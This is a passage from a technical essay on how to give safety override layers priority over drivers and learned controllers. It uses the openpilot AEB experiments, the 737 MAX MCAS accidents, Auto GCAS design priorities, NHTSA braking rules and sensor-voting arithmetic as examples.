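The results for mixed faults are harder to interpret. The driver alone prevented 69.17% of the accidents, while all three measures together prevented only 50 to 51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to AEB's priority over the driver. Most of these accidents were lane departures, which AEB is not designed to prevent, yet it could override a driver who might have avoided the accident by steering.

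This may be part of the reason, but the researchers' figures don't establish it. Without AEB, the result fell from 69.17% to 38.33% when they added the command check, the lowest-priority measure, to the driver. Adding AEB to that pair raised the result by about 12 or 13 points. Testing their explanation would require runs with the driver and AEB but no command check, and there were none.

Lane departures rose from 22.5% to 54.17% of runs when the check was added, although the driver steered in 32.5% of runs both with and without it. It is unclear why a limit on acceleration would do this. One guess is that the simulated check also restricted the driver's own commands, which would have weakened the driver's emergency manoeuvres. Chance may also play a role, because the 120 runs are 12 situations repeated ten times. If repeats of a situation tend to end the same way, one situation can change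 the result by 8.3 percentage points.

The driver's advantage over the full set of measures did not depend on quick reactions. Even with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds, the driver alone prevented 53.33% of the accidents from mixed faults. But this driver is simulated, follows fixed rules and is never distracted.

The researchers also tested giving the top rank to a component that takes more into account, a small neural network that received correct sensor data and took over when its commands differed from openpilot's for long enough. It prevented fewer accidents than the driver for every type of fault, and only 23.08% for mixed faults. With distance faults, it almost eliminated collisions with the car ahead, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.83% of the runs. A better network might do better, but these results favour simple braking with its own sensor over a learned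 supervisor, at least for the one danger AEB is built to detect.

### A simple function that overpowered two crews

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In each case, conventional software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

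The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contains no learned parts. The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. The engines' size and position made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became unusually large. MCAS corrected the feel by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop and the pilot had to pull harder.

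The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its review of the aircraft (FAA (2020)), identified three faults in how MCAS used its authority:

- It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error during an earlier repair.
- It repeated itself. A pilot could move the stabilizer back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again.
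- Each command moved the stabilizer by a further amount, regardless of where it already was. After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

Pulling the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down movements of the stabilizer, but Boeing had disabled this protection while MCAS was active. The pilots' switch still had priority over MCAS. They could override MCAS every time and still lose control, because it kept repeating its command and they did not always fully reverse the movement.

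Boeing had assumed a crew would react to a wrong movement within three seconds. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then switched off the electric stabilizer control and landed safely. The crew on the next flight faced several alarms at once and never identified the cause. An override switch is therefore weak protection if people have to work out under pressure that they need it.

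Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the pilots' actions. The Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human performance. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

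The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made new software mandatory. MCAS now needs readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight and a light alerts the crew. It may act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large. It must also stop moving the stabilizer before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

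Some commenters on the new rules, including the families of those who died in Ethiopia, objected to keeping MCAS or to losing it after a failure. The FAA replied that the aircraft can continue and land safely without it. Designers of a safety layer for a learned controller often can't give that answer. If the layer switches itself off in a driverless car, no driver is there to supervise the network.

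MCAS was not meant to catch errors by a learned controller, and it overpowered a trained crew. But it fits the usual description of a trustworthy override because it was simple, had no learned parts and followed its specification.

### Why avoiding the ground comes third

Auto GCAS, the US Air Force's ground collision avoidance system, has similar power over an aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it finds the aircraft's position by GPS and compares the projected flight path with a digital terrain map.

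Its developers nevertheless ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. For civil light aircraft, the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* says the most important requirement is that such a system not make safety worse.

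The ranking determines when the system must stay passive. For example, Hobbs and colleagues say that Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, or if the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack. Its manoeuvre must never leave the aircraft uncontrollable, and the system must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends.

After a failure, Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge, whereas the renewed permission described for cars stops the vehicle if the safety unit fails. Both designs can be right, because a fighter cannot stop in the air and normally has a conscious pilot.

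Not interfering, the second priority, has to do with trust. In a study of the system's development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. If a system could prevent 95% of ground collisions but half the pilots switched it off out of annoyance, it would prevent 47.5% across the fleet. A system that intervened less often and prevented 80% would do much better if pilots left it on. The developers also gave pilots a choice between a normal mode and one with smaller safety margins for low flying, so pilots who want fewer interventions don't have to give up all protection.

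This order does not suit every machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the aircraft with a lift, whose doors must not close on a person. A false alarm only keeps the doors open, and people can take the stairs, so the designers should accept many false alarms to avoid missing a person once.

### Rules against needless braking

Carmakers face the same choice with AEB. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard that requires AEB on all new light vehicles. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) includes tests for false activation as well as for real obstacles. In one false-activation test, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches at roadworks, and in another it passes between two parked cars. In both, automatic braking must add less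 than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s<sup>2</sup>) to any braking by the driver.

These tests can expose a system that confuses a metal plate with a car. They reveal little about how often a system will brake unnecessarily in a year of ordinary driving, because that depends on thousands of scenes that no test track contains.

The standard gave carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply, but it is unclear when it will apply. An amendment in the Federal Register of November 2024 clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* in April 2026 that the litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had made it uncertain whether, when and in what form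 the standard would take effect.

NHTSA can also act against needless braking in cars already on the road. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 because a software update could cause false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. In 2024, NHTSA escalated an investigation of about 3 million Hondas after drivers reported hard braking with nothing in the way.

### When braking or stopping is the wrong response

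In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) analysed which openpilot commands could be dangerous. One of the three hazards they list is a full stop with no vehicle ahead, because it can cause congestion or a collision with the vehicle behind. Failing to brake is dangerous when the car is closing in on the one ahead, but braking is dangerous when the gap is already large and not shrinking.

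Braking for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 20 metres (one second) apart, and the first needlessly brakes at 7 m/s<sup>2</sup>. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. When the second car starts braking, the first is already 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 m/s slower, and this difference remains until they collide at a closing speed of 38 km/h.

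Stopping can also leave a vehicle in a more dangerous place, such as on a level crossing or in a tunnel with a fire. A car that could stop safely on an empty road may therefore need a different backup plan a minute later.

Some machines cannot stop safely. A fixed-wing aircraft needs speed to stay in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle in which it can wait safely. For a spacecraft near another one, they suggest an orbit that keeps its distance without using fuel. The pendulum that Nesti and colleagues balanced falls over if its motor stops, and a walking robot can too. The safety layer for such a machine has to keep controlling it, which takes a more complicated program than applying a brake, so the layer loses much of the simplicity that justified its priority.

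### Limits on force and duration

Limiting how hard or how long the safety layer may act can make a wrong intervention less harmful. The table applies such limits to the two cars above. In the real emergency, the obstacle is stationary and the brakes respond at once.

| Limit on the safety layer | False alarm, car one second behind | Real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None (7 m/s<sup>2</sup> to a standstill) | collision at a closing speed of 38 km/h | stops in 28.6 m |
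| Half force (3.5 m/s<sup>2</sup>) | gap shrinks to 12 m, no collision | stops in 57.1 m |
| Full force for 0.5 seconds | gap shrinks to 15 m, no collision | slows to 59 km/h and does not stop |

With either limit, the car avoids the rear-end collision but hits an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The safety layer remains almost as predictable, because the limit is one fixed number and the layer still overrules the learned controller up to that number. But engineers can no longer promise that the car will stop whenever full braking would have been enough.

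A limit on a safety layer has to cover the total effect of its actions. The original MCAS limited each movement of the stabilizer but not their sum. The new version stops at a stabilizer position that leaves the pilots enough control, so repeated movements can't take that control away.

Designers can also limit the safety layer to one actuator. AEB could keep absolute priority over the brakes while the driver or the learned controller keeps the steering. This rule is just as fixed as the original, and it would avoid the conflict that Chen and colleagues suspect. Braking would still affect steering, because a tyre that is braking hard has less grip left for turning.

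### Independent sensors and agreement between monitors

In the experiment with distance faults, a separate sensor raised AEB's success rate from 19.17% to 100%. But a second sensor also introduces conflicting readings, and designers need a rule for handling them.

Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm in 1 in every 1,000 harmless situations and misses 1 in every 100 real dangers. If their errors are independent, the rules compare as follows.

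| The car brakes if | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| the only monitor detects danger | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| either of two does | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| both of two do | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| at least two of three do | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring both monitors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but doubles the misses. That suits MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. A driverless car would need three monitors to reduce both false alarms and misses, and the figures are too optimistic if fog or another common cause affects several monitors at once.

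Voting makes the safety layer's response time less predictable. The layer can act only after enough monitors have responded, so the slowest one it needs sets the delay. Engineers also have to decide what happens when a monitor fails. If the car still requires two votes when only two monitors remain, it will miss dangers more often, but its behaviour on a clear road won't change.

### Priority that depends on the situation

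The most flexible remedy is to let the safety layer win only in some situations. Auto GCAS makes exceptions for landing and refuelling, and under Uber's later agreement with Volvo, the priority between the two braking systems also depended on circumstances. AEB could also respond to a vehicle close behind, and might then start braking earlier and more gently.

This remedy also reduces predictability the most. Each exception depends on a correct signal. If a faulty switch indicates that the landing gear is down, a system that stays passive during landings will let the aircraft fly into a hill. Testers must now determine in which situations the override works, and that depends on more sensors than the override itself uses. Uber also made an exception when it delayed emergency braking for a second to avoid false alarms, and the delay applied in the situations where braking was most urgent.

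Auto GCAS's exceptions are manageable because they are few and most depend on signals the aircraft already has, such as its speed. An exception such as "unless the driver seems to be handling it" would require the safety layer to judge a person's intentions, and engineers would have trouble verifying that judgment with the methods they use for simple programs.

Two safety layers can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit both the ground and another aircraft, and a system that only avoids the ground could pull up into the other aircraft. Giving both layers absolute priority over the pilot does not settle which layer prevails. Hobbs and colleagues describe a combined system, Auto ICAS, that accounts for both dangers and can choose a better manoeuvre than either system would alone. They call the best way to design such combinations an area of active research.
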